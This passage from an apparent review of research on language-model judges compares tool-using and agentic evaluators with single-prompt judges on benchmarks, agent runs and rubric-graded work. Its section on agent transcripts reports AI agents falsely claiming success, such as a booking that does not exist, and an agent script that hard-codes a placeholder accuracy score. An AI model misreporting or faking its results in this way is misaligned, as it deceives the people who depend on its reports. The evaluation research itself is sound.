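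The agent lowered accuracy by up to nine points on easy code, possibly because running the code added noise. The pairs come from RewardBench and are based on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Judges based on GPT-4 models already score above 97% on these pairs without the tools.

### Arithmetic and mathematics

The results for mathematics depend heavily on which problems the researchers chose. One set comes from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Findeis and colleagues kept the 116 problems where GPT-4o's answer differed from the collection's and paired the two answers, labelling the collection's as correct. They also checked these labels, partly by solving the problems themselves, and found two cases where GPT-4o's answer was right.

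The agents scored about 56% on this set, or roughly 65 of the 116 pairs. Random guessing would get 58 pairs right on average, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The Arena-Hard judge, which uses one prompt and no tools, scored higher than every version of the agent.

One of the problems shows why running code may not help. Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90 and makes $7.50 a year from it after costs. The question is how many years it will take before he starts earning money. Both responses divide 90 by 7.5 to get 12. One answers 12 years, and the other answers 13 because Carlos has only broken even after 12. The label favours 13. Python would confirm the division in both, but the responses disagree about what the question means. GPT-4o had already misread or miscalculated all but two of the problems in the set.

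The other set, RewardMATH, has 483 problems. Each has one correct solution and nine wrong ones, and Findeis and colleagues picked one of the wrong ones at random. This time, the agent clearly beat the Arena-Hard judge. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two sets that allow the same comparison, all with GPT-4o.

| Pairs | Minimal prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Agent, minimal fallback | Agent, Arena-Hard fallback |
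|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 63 | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| RewardMATH | 75.4 | 87.9 | 92.8 | 92.6 |

A better prompt again accounts for most of the gain over the minimal judge, 12.5 of 17.3 points. But the remaining difference is larger than on the factual pairs. The tools reduced the Arena-Hard judge's error rate from 12.1% to 7.4%, which is about 22 fewer errors. Findeis and colleagues ran the agent only once on this set, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

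### Pairs outside the tools' reach

Most requests to a chatbot don't involve code, mathematics or long lists of facts. To see whether the tools reduce accuracy on such requests, Findeis and colleagues tested them on 1,554 pairs from RewardBench's chat and safety categories. With the tools, accuracy fell by less than two points for every GPT-4 judge and rose slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The loss was small largely because the agent rarely used its tools. It fell back on the single-prompt judge for 73.9% of the pairs, so the whole change came from the other 26%, or about 400 pairs. If the overall loss was two points, the loss on those pairs was nearly eight. An evaluator that always searched could therefore do considerably worse on general requests.

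However, the tools didn't cause most of the failures the researchers examined. The single-prompt judge had also been wrong in 18 of the 30 cases.

### Access to tools and the cost of using them

The agent gives GPT-4o both tools and a fixed procedure for using them. To test the tools without the procedure, Findeis and colleagues gave the ordinary GPT-4o judges a search tool and a code interpreter, but left out the domain questions, the specialised prompts and the separate final call. Adding the tools didn't improve the judges' results on any of the four sets tested, and sometimes made them worse. With the Arena-Hard prompt, GPT-4o often failed to follow the required output format, so it gave no usable verdict. At least for this 2024 model, the gains depended on the procedure as well as the tools.

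The agent's own steps took most of the computation in Findeis and colleagues' experiments, so they reused the tool runs. They don't report a price. With ten facts in each answer, a pair takes 45 model calls, not counting those that decide what to search for. On 100 such pairs, getting two more verdicts right than Arena-Hard would take thousands of additional calls and up to 6,000 searches. The experiments include no baseline with a similar amount of computation, such as a vote over dozens of runs of the Arena-Hard judge.

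### Eight systems in one table

The survey by You and colleagues compares a larger set of agentic evaluators and reasoning reward models, but with fewer controls. They took some scores from earlier papers and produced the rest by running published code. All scores are percentages.

| System | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge 8B | Agentic, trained to run code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
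| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic, reward model plus checks | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic, one check per aspect | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic, tools chosen by type of reasoning | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agentic, trained to use tools | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM 7B | One call | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM 7B | One call | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
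| RM-R1 7B | One call | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

You et al. conclude that agentic evaluators have no consistent advantage. TIR-Judge leads on RM-Bench by almost ten points, but two of the reward models score slightly higher than it does on JudgeBench, and the other four agentic systems score much lower on both benchmarks.

The survey gives the wrong JudgeBench score for TIR-Judge, though. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced TIR-Judge in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. The survey's RewardBench and RM-Bench scores match that paper's results for an 8B model that compares two responses directly. But the survey's JudgeBench score of 66.7% and all four subject scores behind it belong to a 4B model that grades each response separately. The 8B model scored 72.0%, which puts TIR-Judge first on all three benchmarks.

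The table is not a test of agentic evaluation, because the systems also differ in training and size. The reward models' training sets ranged from 10,000 examples for Think-RM to 420,000 for RRM, while Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent used Qwen3-8B without any special training. The survey includes only the 7B reward models, but Xu and colleagues also list larger ones. RM-R1 32B scores 78.4% on JudgeBench and RRM 32B scores 85.4% on RM-Bench, both higher than TIR-Judge 8B, and neither runs any code.

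Xu and colleagues also tested plain Qwen3-8B as a single-prompt judge, the baseline missing from the survey. It compared the two responses in one call and scored 87.0% on RewardBench, 77.9% on RM-Bench and 67.5% on JudgeBench. Both untrained evaluators built on the same model scored lower on all three benchmarks.

Multi-Agent Verification grades each response separately, so a fairer baseline is Qwen3-8B grading the same way, which scored 79.2%, 69.3% and 64.9%. Multi-Agent Verification scores almost four points higher than this baseline on RewardBench but 20 points lower on JudgeBench. The two research teams used their own prompts and settings, so these gaps are only rough estimates of the extra steps' effect.

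The Agentic Reward Model's scores on JudgeBench give some idea of how much such choices matter. It scored 51.9% in the survey, where its checks ran on older Llama and Qwen models, and 59.4% when Xu and colleagues used Qwen3.

### Scores below 50%

An evaluator with several steps may do worse than a coin flip because it consistently favours a feature of the wrong responses, as happened on the APPS pairs. Scoring rules can also push a score below 50%, even if the judge is right more often than it is wrong.

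Ties are a likely cause of accuracy below 50% when an evaluator grades responses separately. Suppose it rates the better response higher on 40 of 100 pairs, rates the worse one higher on 25 and gives equal scores on 35. Its accuracy is 57.5% if a tie counts as half right, but 40% if a tie counts as wrong. Multi-Agent Verification scores a response by counting approvals, so two responses can easily tie. You et al. don't specify how they treated ties, which makes the method's 44.8% on JudgeBench hard to interpret.

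*Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) compares eight evaluation protocols on the same pairs and base models, and counts every missing or unreadable verdict as an error. Under that rule, a judge that gives a verdict on 75% of pairs and gets 60% of those verdicts right would score 45%. The study also reports how often each protocol produces a verdict, so readers can tell whether a low score comes from wrong verdicts or from missing or unreadable ones.

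Giving a judge tools makes it more likely to return no verdict. When Xu and colleagues gave a code tool to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.4% to 90.1%. They found that the model sometimes kept calling the tool until it reached the limit, and in some cases didn't finish properly.

Xu and colleagues show the judge each pair in one random order. Tan and colleagues use both orders for JudgeBench, which is a stricter test. TIR-Judge's 72.0% is therefore not comparable with the 80.9% that Tan and colleagues reported for o3-mini.

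### Training a judge to run code

The "TIR" in TIR-Judge stands for "tool-integrated reasoning". The model writes some reasoning and a short Python program, then other software runs the program and adds the output to the model's context. The model can then write another program or give its verdict.

In one example, the request is for a letter entirely in capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge writes a program that counts the Os and checks the capitals. The program finds 58 Os in response A and 60 in response B, but B also contains lower-case letters, so TIR-Judge picks A. Plain Qwen3-8B counts by reading and gets 23 for A and 20 for B. It concludes that both responses fail, then picks B for having more Os, although its own count for B is lower.

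Xu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples with known labels. The reward was

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9B)

where R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. B is 1 if the output follows the required format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict reached with a program that crashes therefore earns only 0.1. On chat and safety prompts, B is 1 only if the model uses no tools at all, so it also learns when to leave them alone.

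The next table compares Qwen3-8B before and after this training. The middle column is the untrained model with the same Python tool. All scores are percentages from direct comparisons of two responses. The first three benchmarks cover questions with checkable answers, instruction following and code.

| Benchmark | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
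| IFBench | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
| RewardBench | 87.0 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 77.9 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.0 |

Simply adding the tool made almost no difference on four of the benchmarks and clearly hurt results on the other two. This agrees with the GPT-4o results of Findeis and colleagues. Findeis and colleagues solved the problem with a fixed procedure, while Xu and colleagues used training.

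The gains were largest where a short program can check the answer. In PPE Correctness, which draws on five sets of problems, accuracy rose by 22.4 points on instructions such as the one about capital letters, 13.8 on mathematics and 11.0 on short programs. It rose by only 2.8 and 1.2 points on the two sets that rely more on academic knowledge, which Python can't look up. JudgeBench shows the same pattern, with gains of 8.3 points on reasoning and 0.6 on knowledge.

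Some of the improvement came from the training itself. Accuracy on RM-Bench's safety pairs rose from 88.6% to 93.9%, even though the reward discouraged tool use on such prompts. The training data also included many instructions with automatic checks, so the model had trained on requests like those in the test.

To isolate the effect of the tool, Xu and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with the tool was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. This controlled comparison is the best evidence that running code improves verdicts on preference pairs.

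But the experiment leaves out a strong and simple alternative, Qwen3's built-in thinking mode, which Xu and colleagues kept off in their starting model. Jayarao and colleagues got 89.7% on RewardBench from the smaller Qwen3-4B just by switching that mode on, about the same as the 89.1% for TIR-Judge 8B. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the prompts and the treatment of response order differed, but on that benchmark a longer single call may do as well as code execution and special training together. It isn't clear that combining thinking with tools would add much. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test of judges that use tools, greater reasoning effort did not consistently raise accuracy.

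TIR-Judge is at least cheap to train. Xu and colleagues put the cost at about $690 for the 8B model, or $340 for a version that first learned from a larger model's examples. They also found that TIR-Judge took no longer to run than the text-only judges they compared it with, partly because they had favoured short solutions with few tool calls when choosing training examples.

They then used TIR-Judge to pick the best of 16 answers to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. For the model Qwen2.5-32B, a single answer was right on three problems and the most common answer on four. RRM 7B picked a right answer on eight and TIR-Judge on 13. For a stronger model that reasons at length, however, the most common answer was right on 26 problems and TIR-Judge's choice on 25. When the answering model is usually right, choosing its most common answer works just as well as using a judge.

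### Missing facts

A code tool doesn't help a judge much with facts, even when the judge has been trained to use it. On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of four responses, TIR-Judge 8B scored 84.1% on mathematics, nine points above Claude Opus 4, a much larger model from Anthropic. On factual questions it scored 64.8%, 18 points below Claude Opus 4.

*OpenReward* (2025) applies similar training to retrieval, to teach the judge to look up evidence for long answers that require a lot of knowledge. It reportedly did much better than existing judges on five datasets. Three of these were collected for the project, so the result needs confirmation on other researchers' data.

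*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures the value of evidence more directly, by comparing judges that see only a system's output with judges that also see the source material. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with documents, the best judge without the documents had a balanced accuracy of 58.7% (chance is 50%), while the worst judge with them reached 77.5%. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied texts, the most capable judge without the source also did worse than a mid-tier judge with it.

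On these tasks, seeing the evidence mattered more than having a better model. But the comparison favours evidence in two ways. The labels record whether a particular document supports a claim, so a judge without the document can't see what it has to assess. The judges with the document were also given the right one and didn't have to find it. An evaluator that searches the web may find an outdated page or nothing, so its gain should be smaller.

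One way to limit both the cost and the harm of searching is to search only when the judge is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has the judge first assess an answer from its own knowledge and keeps the verdict if the judge is confident. Otherwise, the judge searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it passes the case to a person. This keeps search results from overturning verdicts that the judge can reach reliably without them. It can't correct a verdict that is confident but wrong, because the judge never runs a search in that case.

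## Grading the work of AI agents

When a judge compares two chatbot answers, its prompt contains everything it has to grade. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, and much of its work ends up outside the judge's prompt, in files, databases or web accounts. The judge usually gets a transcript of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent stops. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no booking exists.

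### What the transcript leaves out

False reports of success are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers nearly 12,000 agent runs on two benchmarks. On the customer-service benchmark, agents wrongly reported success in 3% of their failures with telecom requests, but in 45 to 48% of failures in some other areas. Language-model judges were bad at catching these false reports. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word counts found four to eight times as many as the best judge. The classifiers had no access to the environment either, so the text must have contained clues that the judges missed.

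Judges also fail to recognise real successes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 30 judges on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. Some judges marked a finished task as failed because the change, such as deleting an item from a database, wasn't visible in the screenshots, so studying them more carefully wouldn't help.

### DevAI and its human labels

An evaluator that can open the agent's files might avoid both errors. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built one and tested it on DevAI, their set of 55 small AI development projects. The projects have 365 requirements in total, some of which depend on others. One project is to write a program that recognises emotions in speech. Its requirements include loading a particular dataset, implementing a particular type of model and saving the accuracy to a named file.

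Three open-source coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every project. All three ran on GPT-4o and had 30 minutes per project. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed just one project in full and met a little under 45% of the requirements overall, or about 29% if a requirement counts only when its prerequisites are also met.

Three experts from the research team graded every requirement separately, which took 58 hours. Each pair disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of the verdicts. The three then discussed their disagreements for another 28.5 person-hours until they reached a consensus, which became the reference label. As a check, ten more experts graded seven of the projects, and their majority verdict matched the consensus 95% of the time.

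Two of the three original graders said they inspected the code and results without running anything. If a program looked right but would have crashed, the consensus labels could be wrong, and an evaluator that also only reads files could make the same mistake.

### Ninety per cent against seventy

Zhuge and colleagues designed the evaluator with eight modules:

- Graph maps the project's files and how they depend on each other.
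- Locate picks up to five files that matter for a requirement.
- Read opens files in 33 formats, including images and video.
- Search looks for relevant pieces of code.
- Retrieve extracts the relevant parts of the transcript.
- Planning decides what to do next.
- Memory stores earlier verdicts.
- Ask decides whether the evidence satisfies the requirement.

None of the modules runs the agent's program, but reading the code can be enough to catch a made-up result. In one OpenHands run, the agent wrote a script to measure how well its object detector worked. The script sets the main accuracy score to 0.0, with a comment that a real calculation should replace it. An evaluator that reads the script can detect this, while one that only checks whether the results file exists could mark the requirement as met.

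The final version leaves out search, planning and memory. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the human consensus, in percent. The figures in brackets are Cohen's kappa, calculated from the agreement rate and the shares of requirements that the grader and the human consensus each marked as met.

| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt judge, no transcript | 84.2 (0.52) | 65.3 (0.25) | 60.4 (0.11) | 69.9 |
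| Agentic evaluator, no transcript | 88.5 (0.68) | 83.9 (0.68) | 90.4 (0.80) | 87.6 |
| Single-prompt judge with transcript | 68.9 (0.18) | 71.9 (0.42) | 70.8 (0.40) | 70.5 |
| Agentic evaluator with transcript | 92.1 (0.77) | 86.6 (0.73) | 90.2 (0.80) | 89.6 |
| One human grader, average of three | 89.3 | 84.9 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| Majority of the three human graders | 95.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.4 |

The agentic evaluator agreed with the consensus about 90% of the time and the single-prompt judge about 70%. The gap is even larger when measured by kappa, because some of the single-prompt judge's agreement comes from the high share of failures. MetaGPT met only 22% of its requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as unmet would agree with the consensus 78% of the time. When given the transcript, the single-prompt judge agreed less often than that.

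The evaluator also beat the average human grader, but that average includes one who agreed with the consensus only 79% of the time. The other two agreed with it 91% and 90% of the time, about the same as the evaluator. All three had helped to form the consensus, which probably raised their scores.

A judge can get an agent's overall score right while making many mistakes on individual requirements. With the transcript, the single-prompt judge passed 43.2% of OpenHands's requirements, just one requirement more than the consensus, which passed 42.9%. But 29% of the judge's verdicts were wrong, and the wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancelled out. Those verdicts could be used to rank OpenHands fairly, but they would give its developers poor guidance on what to fix.

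Zhuge and colleagues report that the evaluator saved almost 98% of both the time and the money spent on human grading. The human grading took 86.5 hours, which they priced at $15 an hour, or $1,297.50. The evaluator took about two hours and cost $30.58. However, the human figure covers three graders and their discussions. One person needed about 19 hours, so the saving over a single grader is closer to 90%. The single-prompt judge cost $29.63, almost as much as the evaluator, but finished in 11 minutes.

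### Adding the modules one at a time

To find out which modules mattered, Zhuge and colleagues added them one by one and graded OpenHands's work after each addition. They dropped the search module before adding the retrieve module.

| Module added | Agreement with consensus |
|---|---|
| Ask | 65.0% |
| Graph | 76.0% |
| Read | 82.2% |
| Locate | 90.4% |
| Search | 86.1% |
| Retrieve, without search | 90.2% |
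| Planning | 88.5% |
| Memory | 88.0% |

The graph, read and locate components account for the whole improvement. Search lowered agreement by more than four points, and two other search methods also did worse than no search. Zhuge and colleagues think the projects were too small to need search, since most had no more than a few hundred lines of code.

Planning and memory didn't help either. Zhuge and colleagues found the plans unstable, which made the evidence inconsistent. They had expected memory to be useful because many requirements are connected, but a mistaken verdict on one requirement could lead to mistakes on later ones. The measured losses were small, about six verdicts for planning and two more for memory, so they could be due to chance.

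Retrieve made a difference of one verdict for OpenHands, but it raised agreement on GPT-Pilot from 83.9% to 86.6%. That gain depended on which part of a long transcript the evaluator kept. Cutting the beginning did no harm, but cutting the end lowered agreement to 82.5%, probably because the last steps contain the most information about the finished project.

Zhuge and colleagues chose the modules using the same projects and labels that they used for the final results, so the 90% figure may be slightly too high for new projects.

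### How much comes from the evidence

The agentic evaluator may have done better than the single-prompt judge because it had access to more of the work or because it examined the work more carefully. Separating these explanations would require giving the single-prompt judge the same files. Zhuge and colleagues don't specify exactly which files it received, and they report no test that gave it the files the locate module picked.

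The single-prompt judge cost about as much as the evaluator, and Zhuge and colleagues attribute this to the judge having no way to select relevant material. They note that all of a project's code would usually have fitted into one prompt. Both points suggest that the judge received a lot of text. But without the transcript, it passed only 11.5% of OpenHands's requirements, about a quarter of the share passed by consensus, which may mean it couldn't find evidence that the work had been done.

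The module results suggest that roughly two thirds of the gain came from evidence and one third from selecting it. Graph and read, which supply information about the files, together added 17 points. Locate added eight by narrowing down what the model has to read, without supplying new information. Adding the modules in a different order could change the split, since opening files is more useful once the evaluator knows which ones to open. Selection may matter because long inputs make judges less accurate, as Peng and colleagues found with records of coding work.

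Mohammadi (2026) separated evidence from instructions more cleanly in *trajectory-judge*. The test used 400 runs of a simulated support desk, some correct and others with one deliberately added fault. Mohammadi measured how much more often a judge flagged the faulty runs than the correct runs they came from. On this scale, 0 means the judge can't tell them apart and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

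Some of the faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and reply scored 0 on these, because its input was identical for the faulty and correct runs. It flagged 34 to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct ones just as often. When the judge saw every step, its score rose to 0.69, even though the prompt still asked only about the reply. Telling it to check each step raised the score to 1.00. So on this test, most of the improvement came from showing the judge the steps, and the rest came from one instruction. The faults were artificial and the judge was a single 14B model, so the split could differ for real agents.

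Ordinary software can collect the evidence for the judge. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), it reconstructs the environment after each attempt, looks up the relevant records and puts them in the judges' prompts. If the lookup fails, the judges abstain, so missing evidence doesn't count as a failure by the agent. This could give a single-prompt judge much of an agentic evaluator's advantage, provided the developers know in advance which records matter.

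### The same model with and without the environment

*AJ-Bench* compares judges on 516 agent runs involving web research, files and databases, and office documents. In the basic condition, the model judges from the material in its prompt. In the other, the same model can also use tools to browse the web or inspect a copy of the environment as the agent left it. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of runs passed by the judge that are real successes with the share of real successes that the judge passes.

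Access raised the F1 score of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, from 59.0 to 72.4, and that of the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. About half of the office runs succeeded, so a judge that passed all of them would score 67. GPT-5 mini scored below 67 on presentations, text documents and spreadsheets without access, and between 72 and 82 with it.

But the gain was uneven. On database tasks, GPT-5 mini improved by less than two points. On file tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with access, falling from 69.8 to 62.7. A stronger model can at least partly make up for missing access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 overall without any tools, more than GPT-5 mini did with them.

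These comparisons change both the evidence and the procedure, because a judge with tools also works in a loop. A smaller experiment in *AJ-Bench* keeps the model and tools the same and changes only the software that runs the loop. The replacement, ReAct, makes the model write out its reasoning before each action. On presentations, switching to ReAct lowered GPT-5 mini's score from 76.3 to 64.9 but raised DeepSeek's from 83.1 to 95.2. With only 42 presentation runs, a few verdicts could account for much of either change. On broad web searches, GPT-5 mini with ReAct scored 51.1, almost ten points below its score with no tools.

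Once a judge has access, its main problem is interpreting what it finds. In every category, more than three quarters of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading a tool's output or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found those copies and considered the strict reading of the task, under which the agent had failed, but decided that the agent's interpretation was defensible and passed the run.

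More evidence doesn't always help a single judge. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested judges that look for harm caused by agents. They kept the base model and the definition of harm the same, and gave the judge the transcript, access to the final environment, or both. The transcript-only and environment-only judges missed different cases, so combining their separate verdicts caught more harm than either did alone, but it also combined their false alarms.

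The judge that saw both the transcript and the environment did no better than the one that saw only the environment. It also made fewer checks, perhaps because the transcript seemed to make some of them unnecessary. The transcript-only judge made a single call while the other two worked in a loop, so this study doesn't fully separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the procedure either.

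### Judging without the environment

Sometimes a judge has nothing to inspect, for example when it has to assess an agent's planned actions before they run. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, studied this situation with 3,808 synthetic business requests. Five models proposed a sequence of tool calls for each request. Six judges marked the choice of tools, their arguments, their order and whether they covered the whole request. A program produced the reference marks by comparing the calls with a known correct sequence. The agreement score gives partial credit, so a judge's mark of 0.5 counts as half right when the program gave 1.

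On hard requests, judges that didn't see the correct sequence reached 77 to 82% agreement. The six judges ranged from a 20B open model to GPT-5.4, but their averages across the five models that proposed the calls were within two points of each other. Agreement for individual pairings of judge and proposing model varied more, from 69% to 85%, and depended mainly on which model had proposed the calls.

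The prompt may explain part of this pattern, because it told judges to give full marks by default. A judge that gave full marks to everything would have an agreement rate equal to the average quality of the calls, so all such judges would have the same rate. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by four to six points for the two weakest proposing models but by at most one point for the other three.

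Extra computation made little difference. Turning on reasoning mode for one judge, QwQ-32B, changed agreement by at most 0.3 points, and combining all six judges did no better than the best one alone. A structured prompt with a rubric for each of the four marks helped more. In one pairing of judge and proposing model, it raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt when the judge also had the correct sequence. In a second pairing, it raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones.

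Even showing judges the correct sequence of calls could lower agreement, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges followed the reference too closely and penalised valid calls in a different order. But when they replaced the reference with one from an unrelated request, Gemini's agreement on medium and hard requests didn't change. If Gemini had been comparing the calls with the reference, the wrong one should have lowered agreement much more. Perhaps Gemini became stricter simply because it was given a reference.

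*SLR-Eval* (2026) tests how well agents review proposed changes to large software projects, such as Linux and Kubernetes. Each agent lists the flaws it finds and how to fix them. Running a program can't show whether most of these criticisms are right, so nine language models compare each list with a rubric. The rubric has 1,726 criteria for 58 proposals, drawn from past discussions among the projects' own experts. The judges get their evidence from these criteria, which is easier than working out from the code whether a criticism is sound.

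This approach limits the judges to what the experts wrote down, so an agent gets no credit for a valid criticism that no expert raised, and loses no points for a mistaken one unless it contradicts the rubric. The best of the 23 agents tested scored 0.447 out of 1. An evaluator that could inspect the code might be able to assess some of the criticisms that the rubric doesn't cover.

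## Agreement with expert graders on proofs, essays and other scored work

A judge of a preference pair only has to decide which response is better, but a marker in a mathematics contest has to give each proof a number. An incomplete proof may deserve partial credit, and the deduction for a gap may be one point or six. A marker who is too lenient or too severe with everyone also gives wrong marks, whereas the same bias wouldn't affect a preference judgment because it shifts both responses equally.

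### Measuring agreement on marks

Suppose an expert and two model-based graders, P and Q, mark five proofs on the scale from 0 to 7 that olympiads use.

| Proof | Expert | Grader P | Grader Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 6 |

P ranks the proofs exactly as the expert does, so it would pick the right winner in all ten possible pairs. Q puts A above B and can't separate C from D, but its marks are closer to the expert's. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the two sets of marks:

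MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷ_i − y_i|

Here ŷ_i is the grader's mark and y_i is the expert's. The error is 2 points for P and 1 point for Q, but P has the higher correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. It ignores a constant shift, so it is 1.00 for P and 0.88 for Q.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging them, so large mistakes count for more. It also separates leniency from other errors:

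RMSE² = bias² + spread²

The bias is the average of ŷ − y, and the spread is how much the errors vary around that average. P's error is all bias, so subtracting 2 from every mark would fix it. Q's bias is only 0.2, so subtracting it would help little. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a six-point disagreement counts 36 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

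Real graders can also give marks that correlate highly with human marks but are inaccurate. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, mark AI-written proofs from two 2025 olympiads in a single call. Its marks had a correlation of 0.66 with the human marks but were off by 2.32 points on average. Giving every proof the average mark would have been off by only 1.87.

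Some models grade much more severely than others. In *MathNet* (2026), four models and human experts graded the same olympiad answers by Claude Opus 4.5. The experts gave it 46.8%, while the models' scores ranged from 31.4% to 72.2%. The models' average was 46.0%, close to the experts' score, because the lenient and severe grades cancelled out. All four models agreed with the experts that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had done better than Claude.

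Changing the instructions can reduce this kind of error without extra steps. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a university exam in discrete mathematics. In early trials, the models sometimes deducted too many points and missed valid partial reasoning. Sapkota and Murshed then wrote a more liberal policy on partial credit, which lowered the average error per question for every model family.

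### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading work against a rubric:

- Single rubric: one call contains the experts' rubric and the response.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the grading starts.
- List of items: a separate call checks each item on the rubric, and a program adds up the points.
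- Criteria decomposition: a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, each with a weight.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for a prompt that grades synthetic examples well.

Five models graded four sets of work that experts had already marked. PERSUADE contains school essays, HarmBench contains responses to harmful requests, BioTAQ contains long answers about biology, and TwistDNA contains records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of which is a reasoning model.

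According to the report, the single rubric gave the largest reduction in normalised error (the mean absolute error as a share of the scale), at 9 to 25 percentage points. This reduction measures the benefit of a better base model, not the effect of the number of steps, because the baseline also used the single rubric, on a weaker model. For HarmBench, the baseline was Prometheus 1 13B, an older open model trained for grading, with an error of 34.6%, against 9.8% for GPT-4.1. For TwistDNA, it was GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that series, with an error of 12.9%, against 3.8% for GPT-4.1.

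Dev and colleagues ran their significance tests against these baselines, on HarmBench and TwistDNA only, with a correction for 20 comparisons on each. They did not test the methods against each other on the same model, but their full results allow that comparison. This table shows the normalised error, in percent, averaged over the five models. Each benchmark has one blank because Dev and colleagues treated the list of items and criteria decomposition as alternatives.

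| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Criteria decomposition | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 12.9 | 13.5 | – | 15.6 | 25.8 |
| HarmBench | 11.9 | 45.4 | – | 25.7 | 20.5 |
| BioTAQ | 16.8 | 18.2 | 14.6 | – | 21.5 |
| TwistDNA | 5.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | – | 19.0 |

The single rubric still had a lower error than criteria decomposition in all ten comparisons, although for GPT-4.1 on the essays the difference was only 0.2 points. Some of the extra error in criteria decomposition may come from its weights. Expert marks were scarce, so Dev and colleagues fitted the weights to 85 synthetic examples, and they suspect that the weights suited those examples better than real work.

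The exception is BioTAQ, where the list of items had the lowest average error. That advantage came entirely from the three smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. BioTAQ has only 48 answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the pattern in ReIFE, where weaker judges gained more from added structure. Checking one item at a time also matches how the experts marked, since their rubrics for BioTAQ list up to 22 separate points.

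The worst results seem to reflect broken prompts rather than a problem with detailed prompts. Four of the five models had exactly the same error on TwistDNA (18.8%) with the optimised prompt, and four of the five had an error of about 43.6% on HarmBench with the rewritten rubric. Different models rarely make identical mistakes, so these judges were probably giving nearly every response the same mark, which a developer would have noticed by looking at a few dozen verdicts.

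### Comparing with a reference answer

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares grading methods on the same five base models, using two sets of competition mathematics with human marks. Three popular multi-step procedures (G-Eval, debate and Chain-of-Verification) consistently did worse than simpler ones. In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft.

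The most dependable method was a single call that compared the student's solution with a reference answer. Its correlation with the human marks was among the top three for all five models and the highest for three. Letting the models reason freely before marking often made the marks less consistent and had no significant effect on agreement with the human marks. Telling the models how to structure their reasoning often improved agreement, especially for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

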